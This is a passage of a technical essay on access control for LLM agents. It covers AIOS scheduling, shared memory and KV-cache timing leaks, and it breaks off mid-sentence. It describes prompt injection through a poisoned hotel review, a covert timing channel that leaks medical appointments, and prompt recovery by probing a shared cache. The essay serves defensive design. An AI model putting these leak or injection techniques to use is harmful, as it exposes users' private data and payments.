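# Operating-system-style access management for LLM agents: how it mediates interaction between agents, and its limits

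## What an operating system for agents is, and what it borrows

An agent operating system is a software layer that manages how LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions, reach the resources they share: the model itself, stored memory, files and outside services. It usually runs on top of a host operating system such as Linux, Windows or macOS. Its designers borrow their vocabulary from conventional operating systems, along with one central mechanism, a layer between programs and resources that can refuse requests. People use the name loosely. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) list model platforms, agent runtimes, orchestration products, data platforms and infrastructure schedulers among the things called an "AI operating system". The narrower sense relevant to access management is a layer that agents have to go through to reach shared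 resources.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function from a sequence of tokens (word fragments) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no lasting state. An agent runs this function in a loop. A program gives the model a text, and the model outputs an action, such as a flight search for certain dates. The program carries out the search, appends the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model outputs an answer instead of an action. The actions available to the agent are its tools, such as a web search, a payment service or a command line. The model's only input on each round is the text, called the context, which contains the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions.

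A model accepts only a limited amount of text per call and keeps nothing afterwards, so the program stores a record elsewhere, called the agent's memory, and copies the parts it needs into later calls. *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the Rutgers University design that shaped much of the current field, defines this memory as the agent's interaction history, which consists of its exchanges with the model and the results of its tool calls. The record may be stored in memory chips, but "memory" here refers to the record rather than the hardware.

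Much of the trouble arises because the user's request, a web page and last week's notes all enter the context as a single stream of text, and the model can't reliably tell which parts carry authority. If a sentence on the web page reads like an order, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

### Three agents on one machine

Mei and colleagues introduce their system with a travel agent that handles a trip request in steps, booking flights, reserving hotels, processing payments and updating the calendar. Suppose a user divides this work among three agents. A travel agent plans and books, and can charge the user's card. A calendar agent reads and writes appointments, a few of them medical. A review summariser, which the user downloaded from a third party, fetches hotel reviews from the web and condenses them. All three call the same model, keep notes in the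 same memory store and run on one laptop under the user's own account. They can affect one another through the shared model, shared memory, direct messages, files and the network.

Agents that share a model have to queue for it. If the summariser submits several hundred reviews at once, the travel agent waits, possibly until the fare it found has gone. Mei and colleagues give this kind of harm as an example, with one agent dominating the model while the others stand idle. They add that in the common agent frameworks of the time, a prompt too large for the free graphics memory failed, and the agent retried until it got through. Sharing a model can also leak information, since how fast one agent gets its answer may depend on what another has just asked. This is a side channel, a leak through an effect of shared use rather than through a permitted read.

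Text in shared memory outlasts the task that produced it. Suppose an attacker plants a claim in a review that a certain hotel takes payment only by transfer to a certain account. The summariser records this as a fact about the hotel, and the next day the travel agent retrieves the note along with its own. Nothing in the wording shows where the claim came from. If the store doesn't limit which notes each agent can read, the summariser can also read the calendar agent's notes on the medical appointments.

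When people speak of agents interacting, they usually mean direct messages. For example, the travel agent asks the calendar agent which days in June are free. The answer may reveal more than the travel agent needs, such as an oncology appointment on the 14th, and the question may contain an instruction that came from a hotel review. A message can also delegate a task, which means handing it over together with some of the sender's authority.

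Files and network connections are outside the agent layer. If the summariser has a command line, it can read the calendar file on disk and send the contents to a web server without messaging another agent or using the memory store. Only the host operating system, or something that hooks into it, can stop that.

The harms on these routes fit categories that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* sorts security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. The leaked appointment, the poisoned hotel note and the blocked queue are examples of these, respectively. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the machine. The summariser fits this description, because the user installed it and wants it to run.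 One of their eight design principles, least common mechanism, is to keep shared mechanisms few, because each one is a potential path for information between users. An agent installation departs from this principle by deliberately sharing its most expensive component, the model.

### Walls, doors and guards

Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, with a door in it and a guard at the door. In their simplest machine, the hardware builds this wall using a special register that holds the start and length of the memory the running program may use. The processor checks every memory reference against these bounds. A program that could change the register could access any part of memory, so the processor allows the register to be loaded only while a privileged bit is on. Only one program runs with the bit on, which Saltzer and Schroeder call the supervisor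 and which is now usually called the kernel. All other programs, the applications, run with the bit off.

An application still needs the kernel's help for some tasks, such as reading a disk. To get it, the application makes a system call, a special operation that turns the privileged bit on and in the same step jumps to an entry point that the kernel's designers fixed in advance. Because the jump and the change of privilege are inseparable, an application can never run code of its own choosing with the bit on. It can only make a request, which the kernel can refuse.

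The result is process isolation. Each running program, or process, has its own stretch of memory, and Saltzer and Schroeder describe it as unaware of the others, except that everything runs more slowly than usual. Even in the ideal case, then, a program given enough time could measure an effect of sharing the machine.

The travel agent has to learn the free days from somewhere, so complete isolation would not work for it. Once sharing is allowed, the guard can decide whom to admit in two classic ways. With an access-control list, the guard keeps a list of who may enter and looks up each caller. The calendar's list might let the calendar agent read and write, the travel agent only read, and the summariser do neither. With capabilities, the caller holds an unforgeable ticket that names the object and the permitted operations, and the guard only inspects the ticket. The travel agent might hold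 a ticket for reading June's free days and none for anything else in the calendar.

Searching a list on every access is slow, but the guard has the requester's identity. A ticket is quick to check, but the system must prevent forgery and control how holders pass tickets on. Tickets also make it harder to tell who is accountable, because the guard doesn't check how the bearer got the ticket. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that most real systems use both, with a list at the level people deal with and short-lived tickets underneath.

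A list works only if the guard can tell callers apart. Operating systems distinguish callers by principal, the entity responsible for what a process does. On an ordinary laptop the principal is the logged-in user, and all three agents run under that user's account. By default, the host has one principal where the user would want three, so its file permissions give the summariser the same access as the calendar agent. This mismatch is much of the case for a separate agent layer.

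Access control systems also differ in who may change the rules. Under discretionary control, as the Saltzer and Schroeder glossary defines it, the creator of an object can change who has access to it. Under mandatory control, which they call "nondiscretionary", the system applies a rule that the creator cannot waive. Military classification is the standard example, since the author of a Top Secret paper may not give it to a friend. The distinction matters more for agents than it did for people. If the calendar agent created the appointment notes and controls access to them at its own discretion, an attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection can also change who has access to the notes. A mandatory rule that medical entries never leave the laptop would still hold, provided that something outside the agent enforces it on every route the entries could take.

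### When a check counts as protection

That proviso is called complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder write, "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle applies during start-up, shutdown and recovery as well as normal operation, and the system must always be able to identify the source of each request. Reusing the result of an earlier check is risky, because the permission may have lapsed since then.

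*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege, the rule that a program should have no more authority than its job requires, had become a staple of the profession, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) argues that agents make both principles harder to apply. Least privilege assumes that someone knows what the job requires, but an agent chooses its steps as it works, and two ways of making the same booking may need different data and disclose it to different companies. Complete mediation assumes that one can find every point where access happens, but a single action by an agent may set off effects in tools, other agents and remote services. Permission at one of these points does not carry over to the next. For example, permission to read the calendar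 to find free days does not allow the travel agent to send what it read to a hosted booking service. Approval can also lapse while a message the agent prepared under it is still queued.

The strictest test for such a checker is three years older than Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it, and it commissioned a study of how to make that safe. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed what he called a reference monitor, which compares every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs with a table of what that program may do. Whatever hardware and software implements the idea has to meet three requirements:

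- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must invoke it on every reference, without exception.
- It must be small enough that analysts can examine and test it completely.

Anderson states that any programs that run with the checking suspended become part of the security apparatus, so they must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Later writers call all the parts that must work correctly the trusted computing base.

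He then applied the test to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register that kept each user's program inside its own memory, which looks like a reference monitor. But programs called on GCOS III to read or write files, and most of GCOS III ran with bounds checking off, so the check was not universal. If GCOS III itself was the monitor, it was far too large to verify, at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. On tampering, Anderson noted only that several teams had already broken in. The example carries over because it is common for a system to have a sound check that its useful work bypasses.

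### From the model as kernel to the model as processor

In December 2023, *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) proposed treating the language model as an operating system's kernel, its context window as memory, external storage as files, tools as peripheral devices and program libraries, user prompts as the user interface, and agents as applications. The aim was to make software easier to write, using plain language and building on a general-purpose model. The paper discusses security near the end, as a direction for future work, and suggests detecting bad tools and agents and intervening against them, much as antivirus software does.

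The same Rutgers group followed with AIOS in March 2024 (Mei et al., later published at COLM 2025, a conference on language modelling), which no longer treats the model as the kernel. AIOS wraps each model as a "core", by analogy with a processor core, and leaves management to the conventional software around it. This change matters because a kernel is by definition part of the trusted computing base. A model used as the kernel would therefore have to be tamper-proof and small enough to verify, and no present model is either. A processor only executes what it receives, and the software around it can check the results.

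| Layer in AIOS | What it contains | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Agents, built with the AIOS development kit or adapted to it | Travel agent, calendar agent, review summariser |
| Kernel | The AIOS kernel (scheduler, model cores, managers for context, memory, storage, tools and access) and the host operating system's kernel | The queue for the model, the shared notes, and Linux |
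| Hardware | Processor, graphics processor, memory, disk, peripherals | The laptop |

For example, when the travel agent needs the user's seating preference, it calls a function in the development kit. The AIOS kernel turns this into a system call, `mem_read`, binds it to a thread and places it in the memory manager's queue. The manager takes the call from the queue and returns the preference. A call to the model becomes `llm_generate`, and the call that makes the booking becomes `tool_run`. When one agent requests another's data, the access manager first looks up whether the requesting agent has permission.

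The AIOS kernel runs as an ordinary application on the host operating system, although the AIOS diagram puts both kernels in one layer. It reaches the disk and the processor through the host's system calls, and an AIOS "system call" involves no privileged bit. An agent is therefore separated from the AIOS kernel only by whatever the host provides between two ordinary programs, which is nothing if both run in the same process. Some queries also bypass the AIOS kernel and go directly to the host's kernel. Mei and colleagues note that they left these out of their diagram of the request path for simplicity. They matter because Anderson's second requirement is that every access go through the reference monitor.

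AIOS focused more on resources than on protection. The paper mentions that agents might exploit their tools, but its experiments measure task success, speed and scaling. The 2026 designs start from security. In June, Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, separated the tools a model can see from the authority to use them. The August draft by Sharma and Shah leaves Linux and Windows outside the agent operating system and relies on them as the lower layer of enforcement. In September, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, proposed a mandatory layer between agents and the host kernel, arguing that checks inside the agents' own process are too easy to bypass. In October, Li and colleagues examined current coding agents as operating systems in their own right, with most of the protections missing.

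Li and colleagues attribute that absence to agent developers' assumption that the model is a cooperative component. Developers added the matching functions within about three years under that assumption, whereas operating-system engineers built each protection against a particular threat, on the premise that a running program may be hostile. This explanation is largely persuasive, but it gives the older field too much credit. Operating-system designers also began by assuming that programs would cooperate, and gave up that assumption when their systems came under attack. Anderson complained in 1972 that the designers of commercial systems had never considered anything but a "benign environment", and that their controls existed to contain accidents.

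For agents, the assumption fails even if every developer is honest and every model is well trained. The travel agent in the example is not malicious, and the summariser need not be, but a stranger can influence both by posting a hotel review. Zhang's threat model therefore allows the adversary to control the model's output, treating the model as Anderson treated the user's program. The surrounding software's guarantees must then hold even for the worst output the model could produce.

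Anderson thought there was little chance of making a system secure by retrofit, and agent operating systems are retrofits to a considerable degree. AIOS, for example, uses adapters to run agents from existing frameworks without changing their code. The adapters find a framework's core functions and redirect calls to AIOS's own functions. A call that the adapter does not redirect never reaches the AIOS kernel.

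## Sharing one model: scheduling, saved context and leakage between agents

The three agents need the model more often than anything else they share, because an agent can't choose its next action without calling it. AIOS, designed by Mei and colleagues, queues calls to the model, as it does for the other resources. Booking a flight in AIOS might take four system calls: `mem_read` to get the user's seat preference, `llm_generate` to choose among the available flights, `tool_run` to make the booking and `sto_write` to save the confirmation.

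Each call has its own thread, a strand of execution that the host operating system can run alongside others. The thread carries the agent's name, the request, a time limit and a few timestamps, and it sleeps until another part of the kernel wakes it. A central scheduler keeps separate queues for the model, memory, storage and tools, each with its own worker, so the travel agent's memory read does not have to wait for the summariser's generations. If a requested tool has reached its limit of simultaneous users, the tool manager moves on to the first request in the queue that it can serve. This design lets work overlap in time, but it does not keep one agent's data from another, because threads in the same process share memory.

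AIOS passes requests from the model queue to an LLM core, a wrapper around a model that offers the same functions whether the model runs on the local graphics processor or on a provider's servers. With a hosted model, AIOS controls only the order in which it sends calls. The provider then places them in its own queue with other customers' requests.

### Whose turn it is

AIOS offers two rules for ordering the queue. First in, first out finishes each call before starting the next. Round robin gives each call a short slice of time and sends any unfinished call to the back. Suppose the summariser, the travel agent and the calendar agent each submit one call at the same moment, in that order. With two-second slices for round robin, and ignoring switching time, the calls finish as follows.

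| Agent | Model time needed | Finishes under first in, first out | Finishes under round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review summariser | 10 s | after 10 s | after 15 s |
| Travel agent | 3 s | after 13 s | after 9 s |
| Calendar agent | 2 s | after 15 s | after 6 s |

The model runs for fifteen seconds either way. Round robin finishes the two short calls earlier and the long one later, and the average finishing time drops from 12.7 seconds to 10. The gain depends on the calls differing in length. Two four-second calls finish after four and eight seconds under first in, first out, but after seven and eight seconds with one-second slices, so the first agent waits three seconds longer and the second finishes no sooner.

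AIOS rotates among system calls, not among agents, so an agent can get a larger share of the model by splitting its work into smaller calls. If the summariser splits its reviews into 300 short calls that each fit within one slice, and submits them just before the travel agent's call, the travel agent waits for all 300 under either rule. A scheduler that rotated first among agents, and then among each agent's calls, would remove the advantage of splitting work. AIOS lists a call named `set_priority`, but neither rule uses priorities in Mei and colleagues' description.

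### Stopping a generation halfway

Round robin needs a way to interrupt the model without losing the work it has done. A model first processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer (prefill), then adds one token at a time (decoding). The AIOS context manager saves different things depending on the phase and on how much of the model it can access.

For a closed model, which returns only text, the context manager saves the text generated so far and later has the model continue from there. An open model also exposes its scores for candidate next tokens, and the software that picks tokens may keep several partial answers while it compares them. In that case the context manager saves the whole search tree. Mei and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt asking whether it will rain at the destination of flight UA057. The scheduler suspends the model partway, and the context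 manager stores the intermediate state. After the state is restored, the model finishes its answer, "Search weather in Paris".

If the slice runs out during prefill, there is no text to save yet, so the context manager saves the KV cache. This cache holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, that the model computes for each token and uses when it processes later tokens. The key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can keep them instead of computing them again.

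All of these snapshots hold an agent's private material in some form. A snapshot of the calendar agent's half-finished answer, for example, may contain the oncology appointment. In the paper's code listing, the context manager is a dictionary that maps identifiers to saved data. The function `gen_restore` takes an identifier and returns the data saved under it. It does not receive the caller's identity, so it cannot check whether the caller owns the data. The access manager's checking function, by contrast, takes the identities of both the requesting agent and the agent whose data is requested.

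The seriousness of this depends on who can call the function. The AIOS development kit offers agents chat, tool use and file operations, and none of these fetches a snapshot by identifier. For a snapshot to leak, an agent would have to reach the kernel's code some other way, or the kernel would have to confuse two identifiers. The listing is also plainly a sketch. As printed, `gen_restore` takes a lock and then calls a second function that waits for the same lock, so the program would hang. The released code presumably differs at least there. Still, nothing in the design would catch a snapshot going to the wrong agent.

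### What the AIOS measurements cover

Mei and colleagues tested AIOS on a single Nvidia A5000 graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The model could process only one prompt at a time, while up to 250 agents ran at once by default. They compared scheduling rules by having agents solve programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. These agents were built with ReAct, a framework that alternates reasoning with actions, and used Llama-3.1-8b, a small open model.

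| Scheduling | Total time | Average wait | 90th-percentile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AIOS | 152.1 min | 9.8 min | 11.0 min |
| First in, first out | 74.2 min | 3.0 min | 5.0 min |
| Round robin | 77.3 min | 3.2 min | 4.2 min |

Nine in ten waits are shorter than the 90th percentile. Nearly all of the improvement comes from having a queue at all. The simplest queue halved the total time, because agents no longer wasted time on prompts that failed for lack of memory. Switching between contexts added about three minutes to round robin's total time but shortened the longest waits. Round robin's average wait was slightly longer, unlike in the worked example, probably because programming exercises of one kind need similar amounts of model time. A workload with one agent that needed far more model time than the others would have tested fairness better.

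Mei and colleagues then raised the number of agents from 250 to 2,000, duplicating problems because HumanEval has only 164. Total time and average wait rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents with AIOS, and faster without it. Proportional growth is a reasonable result for a model that serves one prompt at a time, but it makes the average wait about eight times as long with eight times as many agents.

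Mei and colleagues examined whether agents still do as well on standard benchmarks, how much throughput and waiting times improve, and how the system scales. Success rates stayed level or rose slightly. On GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, the ReAct agents went from 5.5 to 7.3 per cent, which Mei and colleagues attribute to better checking of tool calls and to the handling of conflicts between them. None of the three research questions concerns security, and no experiment had one agent try to read another's data, monopolise the queue or learn anything from response times.

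The performance comparison is also out of date. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) read the code and documentation of ten programs for serving models, including vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source ones. All ten work in steps. In a typical step, the program adds one token to every answer in progress and uses the rest of a fixed token budget to process waiting prompts. For vLLM on one common graphics card, that budget is 2,048 tokens. If a prompt doesn't fit, the scheduler splits it and processes the rest in the next step. Many answers therefore advance together, and a short call no longer has to wait for a long one to finish. Preventing that wait was the main purpose of round robin. By default, however, all ten programs admit waiting requests in order of arrival, so an agent with 300 requests in the queue still delays the agent behind it.

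Newer schedulers plan for whole tasks. *Efficient LLM Serving for Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats an agent's work as a set of model calls, some of which need the results of others, and looks for the order that finishes them all soonest. Finding that order is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance exactly in reasonable time, so the paper uses a greedy rule that favours calls whose opening text is already in the KV cache.

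### Budgets for a shared model

An ordering rule decides who goes next. To limit how much of the model an agent can use in total, the layer needs a budget, and for agents a sensible one is hard to set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the cost of a task as

$$\text{Cost} = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(p_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{in},i} + p_{\text{out}}\, n_{\text{out},i}\right) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} c_j$$

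where $T$ is the number of model calls, $n_{\text{in},i}$ and $n_{\text{out},i}$ are the tokens going in and out on call $i$, the two $p$ terms are prices per token, and $c_j$ is the price of the $j$th of $K$ tool calls. Nobody knows $T$ in advance, because the agent decides after each round whether to continue. The input also grows from round to round, since the program sends the whole history again each time. An agent that adds 500 tokens per round sends 500 on the first call, 1,000 on the second and 20,000 on the fortieth, which comes to 410,000 tokens in total, although only 20,000 of them are ever new. That is in line with *HiveMind* (2026), which puts a single session of a coding agent at 50,000 to 500,000 tokens over dozens of calls.

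*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) concludes that a quota has to cover tokens, tool calls, elapsed time and money at once. An agent stuck in a planning loop may stay within any limit on single calls while its total use climbs, and an agent that makes few model calls may still run an expensive tool. The paper lists scheduling as an open problem because token use is hard to predict and loops are hard to detect.

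The usual way to limit token use is a token bucket. An allowance fills at a rate of $r$ tokens per minute up to a maximum of $b$, and a call goes ahead only if the allowance covers it. The agent can therefore use at most $b + rt$ tokens in any $t$ minutes. The *Guide* recommends such a limit across all agents that share an API key, the credential a provider uses to identify a paying customer. This protects the provider and the user's bill. It does little for the travel agent, because all three agents use the same key, and once the summariser has used up the allowance, the provider rejects calls from all three. The travel agent can be sure of its share only if each agent has its own bucket and the buckets' rates add up to no more than the key's rate. Capacity reserved for an idle agent may then go unused.

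Refusing a model call in the middle of a task also does harm. *HiveMind* points out that an agent whose call fails midway typically cannot recover, because it has already changed files and loses its accumulated context when it restarts. This is an argument for admission control, an old operating-system technique that limits how many jobs start so that they don't run short of resources later. The paper combines it with priorities and the internet's congestion-control rule, under which a sender speeds up gradually until it detects overload, then slows down sharply.

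An agent operating system is well placed to enforce such limits because it can tell the agents apart, which a model provider often can't do. *SMetric* (2026), a scheduling design for providers, has to infer which requests belong to the same agent session because the requests carry no session information and may arrive through a proxy that hides their source.

### The confinement problem

Quotas limit how much an agent can take from the others. Controlling what it can learn from them, or tell them, through the shared model is a separate problem. Butler Lampson described an earlier form of it in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a service program written by someone else and wants to keep the program from passing the data to anyone, including its author. Even without access to files and messages, the program can send a signal by varying how heavily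 it loads the machine, and another program can detect this by timing its own work. Lampson called such routes covert channels because they weren't built for communication. He thought the operating system could mask them, for example by slowing a program to a fixed pace, but expected this to be very inefficient.

The review summariser is a service program of this kind. Suppose the user lets it see the medical appointments to choose a hotel near the hospital, but cuts it off from the network, the shared notes and the other agents. It can still call the model. If it keeps the model busy at some moments and leaves it idle at others, an accomplice with network access can read the pattern from how long its own calls to the model take.

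A covert channel needs a willing sender, whereas a side channel leaks information from a victim that is operating normally. In both cases, the agents make only requests that an access manager would allow. The summariser and the observer, for example, are both permitted to use the model. Complete mediation, which means checking every access, therefore doesn't prevent either kind of leak.

### How a cache gives away someone else's text

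Queueing delays alone mostly show how busy the other agents are, but the KV cache can reveal what they wrote. Reprocessing an agent's history on every call takes a lot of compute, so a server keeps the keys and values for text it has already seen. When a new prompt begins with the same tokens, the server skips that part of the prefill and the answer starts sooner.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) sets out how the lookup works. The server divides a prompt into blocks of $B$ tokens and computes an identifier for each with a hash function $H$, which turns any input into a short string that is practically unique to it:

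$$h_0 = H(\text{tokens}_{0..B-1}), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1},\ \text{tokens}_{jB..(j+1)B-1})$$

Each identifier includes the one before it, so two prompts share only the cached blocks that come before the first block in which they differ. The formula does not include the sender's identity. The cache stores data derived from private text, and the key to each item is the text itself, much as a number was the key to each saved context in AIOS. Anyone who sends the right opening words gets a faster reply, and can infer from it that somebody has recently submitted those words.

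An attacker can use the cache to check guesses about stored text but not to read it directly. This is a smaller leak, but the guesses can be accurate. An agent's prompt can be easier to guess because most of it is a fixed template that anyone with a copy of the program can read, and the private part is a short insertion such as a name or a date.

In *I Know What You Asked*, presented at the NDSS security conference, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how far such guessing can go. They ran Llama2-13B under SGLang on their own server, with a scheduler that serves requests sooner the more cached text they match, so the order of replies showed whether a guess had matched. They counted both full and partial recovery as success. Attempts succeeded 99 per cent of the time when the observer knew the template and wanted the user's input, 98 per cent when it knew the input and wanted the template,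 and 95 per cent when it knew neither. In the hardest of the three test sets, with no prior knowledge, they recovered 56 of 180 prompts completely and 102 in part.

According to Wu and colleagues, the leak occurs only if the cache keeps entries long enough, cache hits are observable, and clients can send many requests with settings of their choice. Recovery got worse once more than 200 simulated users competed for the card's memory and pushed out old entries. Wu and colleagues did not test public cloud services, where a guess may land on a different machine from the one that holds the victim's text.

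Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested commercial services in September and October 2024. They compared response times for prompts that should match a cached one with times for fresh random prompts, and reported caching only when a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million tests. They detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI for one of its embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers for searching), unrelated customers shared the cache. For their chat models, Anthropic and OpenAI shared cached text only within an organisation, as both companies documented. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues informed them.

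Recovering whole prompts was harder. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect a single additional matching token over a real network, and each measurement put their own guess into the cache, which spoiled the next one. They thought the extraction attacks others had simulated were unlikely to be a real-world threat at the time, except against prompts that fill in personal details in a known template. The two studies are compatible because a quiet local server with a scheduler that reacts to the cache leaks far more than a busy public service with many machines. An agent operating system on a laptop or an office server is more like the quiet local server.

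### Separate caches, salts and selective sharing

The direct remedy is to stop sharing cached text between parties that should be kept separate. Gu and colleagues write that per-user caches would prevent leaks between users and should keep much of the speed, since different users seldom send prompts with long identical openings. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that the overlap between users depends heavily on the workload. In one set of multi-turn chats, 9 per cent of the cached material was reusable across users, compared with 31 per cent within a single user's sessions. In a set built from common task prompts, 63 per cent was reusable across users and none within a single user's sessions.

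In preliminary tests by Chu and colleagues, separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3 to 8.9 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3 to 38.9 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter model. In long conversations with two much larger models, the increase reached 50 per cent for Qwen-235B and 118 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

For the three agents on the laptop, separate caches should add much less overhead than that. Two prompts can share saved context only up to the point where they first differ, and the travel agent, the calendar agent and the summariser start from different instructions. Most of what each agent reuses is its own history, which a private cache preserves. The overhead is large when a company runs the same agent, with the same long instructions, for thousands of customers.

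A server can do this without physically separate caches. vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation describes an optional `cache_salt` value in a request, which vLLM includes when it hashes the first block. Each block's hash depends on the one before it, so a different salt changes every hash in the chain, and only requests with the same salt can reuse one another's cache entries.

By 2026, according to Sun and Xiao, commercial services limited their caches to an organisation, a workspace or an account. That does not separate the summariser from the calendar agent, because both use the same account. The provider treats them as one customer, just as the host operating system treats them as one user. Sun and Xiao recommend one salt for each group of parties that trust one another, passed down from the layer that can identify those groups. In an agent operating system that layer is the kernel. The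 AIOS kernel can identify the calling agent, since every system-call thread carries the agent's name, but the published argument list for `llm_generate` contains only the prompt. The kernel would also have to set the salt itself. If agents could supply their own, one that learned or guessed another agent's salt would regain access to that agent's cache.

Selective sharing isolates only sensitive text, to recover some of the lost speed. SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, treats each new cache block as private and shares it only after a check that runs in the background. The check applies simple pattern rules first, then a small language model, and uses the main model for doubtful cases. A monitor also divides the number of different customers using a block by the block's total hits. When a few accounts keep requesting the same block, this ratio falls and SafeKV makes the block private again.

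On the long conversations, SafeKV reduced the added wait from 50 to 12 per cent for Qwen-235B and from 118 to 34 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Across the test workloads it processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches did. On average, an observer failed to tell a sensitive hit from a miss in more than 94 per cent of the test windows. Chu and colleagues express the remaining risk as a product,

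$$P_{\text{leak}} = \alpha_1 \cdot \alpha_{2|1} \cdot \alpha_{3|12}$$

in which each factor is the share of sensitive blocks that a stage misses among those the earlier stages have already missed. The formula looks reassuring, since three small numbers multiply to a tiny one, but text that is hard for one stage is often hard for the next. The small model was right about 97 per cent of the time on ordinary personal data and only about half the time on longer prompts where the context makes something sensitive. And because the main model sees only doubtful cases, a sensitive block that the small model clears with confidence never gets the third check.

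*CachePrune* (2026) follows the same approach but shares entries at a finer grain. Sun and Xiao object to the whole approach because sharing harmless text can still reveal private information. An oncology department's public page on visiting hours contains no personal data, so a classifier would rightly clear it for sharing. But the cache would then reveal something private, that an agent on this laptop has just loaded the page.

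### Hiding the time saved

Gu and colleagues mention that a provider could keep the shared cache and hide cache hits from customers by delaying each hit's reply until it looks like a miss, but Sun and Xiao show that a hit still changes the timing of other requests. A typical server never idles while work is waiting, so when it skips the prefill for one request, every request queued behind it moves forward. On an otherwise idle server, a hit on 1,024 cached tokens made all sixteen requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier, although they had nothing to do with the cached text. Delaying the hit's reply did not change this speedup.

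Sun and Xiao express the leak as an advantage: the probability that an observer answers "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the probability that it answers "cached" when the text is not. Zero means the observer learns nothing, and one means it is always right. With recorded production traffic on a single vLLM server at up to half its capacity, one attempt gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. The result is reliable only if no other customer's request arrives in the short window around the attempt, and such gaps get rarer as traffic grows. If a router ignores the cache when it assigns requests to servers, one attempt tests only the server it reaches. Random delays helped only when they were very long. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server took an average delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the case, which is far more time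 than the cache saves.

They explain that a customer can benefit from a shared cache only through something it observes, such as a shorter wait, and that this observation is also evidence about other customers' text. They apply the standard of noninterference, which requires that one party's secrets make no difference to what another party sees. Suppose that replacing one account's shared text with fresh text changes the probability of anything another account can observe by at most $\varepsilon$. Replacing the text of $k$ accounts then changes that probability by at most $k\varepsilon$. If the observer's benefit can vary over a range $R$, its expected benefit from the text of those $k$ accounts is at most $Rk\varepsilon$. For example, with waits of up to two seconds ($R = 2$), five other accounts ($k = 5$) and an allowed leak of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shared cache can save a customer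 at most a tenth of a second on average, and with no leak allowed it can save nothing. The result covers customers who stay within ordinary rate limits. It is not known whether heavier users could benefit safely.

Sun and Xiao also describe a way to hide cache hits completely on a single server, under strict assumptions about timing. The server simulates a schedule in which no request benefits from another customer's text, and releases each reply at its simulated time. Reusing text across customers still frees processor time for the provider, but it doesn't give customers faster replies.

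Salts are therefore the better choice for an agent operating system whose agents don't trust one another, but they leave Lampson's original channel open. Once the summariser has its own salt, it can't test what the calendar agent wrote, but it can still notice when the calendar agent is busy, because both wait for the same processor. To remove that signal, the scheduler would have to give each agent a fixed share of the model's time and leave that share unused when the agent has nothing to do. With three agents, the travel agent would have the model for only a third of the time, even when the other two were idle.

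## Shared memory and the AIOS access manager

A salt can keep the three agents' cached text separate because no agent needs another's cache entries. Stored memory is harder to divide because the travel agent has good reason to read some of what the calendar agent has written. In AIOS, the access manager controls which agents may read which notes. The memory manager and the storage manager hold the notes, and how they do so affects what an access rule has to cover.

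### Where AIOS keeps an agent's notes

The memory manager gives each agent a fixed-size block of RAM. Mei and colleagues keep the block within the model's maximum context length, so an agent can paste the whole block into one prompt without causing a failure. To save space, the manager stores items in a trie, a tree in which texts with the same opening share a branch. If the summariser saves twenty notes that all begin "Hotel Aurora, guest review, June", the trie stores those words once.

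The argument for the trie depends on overlap among one agent's own items. A single tree for all agents would save more space, but it would have the same problem as the shared prefix cache. An agent that could measure how much space a new note used would learn whether another agent had stored text with the same opening.

The memory manager starts moving items to disk once an agent has used 80 per cent of its block. The operator can change this threshold. The policy, which Mei and colleagues call K-LRU after "least recently used", keeps the items an agent reads often in RAM and evicts the ones it rarely uses. The storage manager writes the evicted items to disk and fetches them when an agent needs them. It uses local files and a vector database, which agents can search by meaning.

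Agents can also call the storage manager directly for files and knowledge bases that should outlast a session. A note may therefore move from RAM to disk, where a rule that guards only `mem_read` would no longer protect it.

### How one agent's hoard displaces another's notes

Mei and colleagues included code for these managers in an appendix to the November 2024 version of their paper. The paper describes a separate memory limit for each agent, but the code compares the limit with the total memory of all agents. When the total is too high, the code evicts items from whichever agent is writing at that moment.

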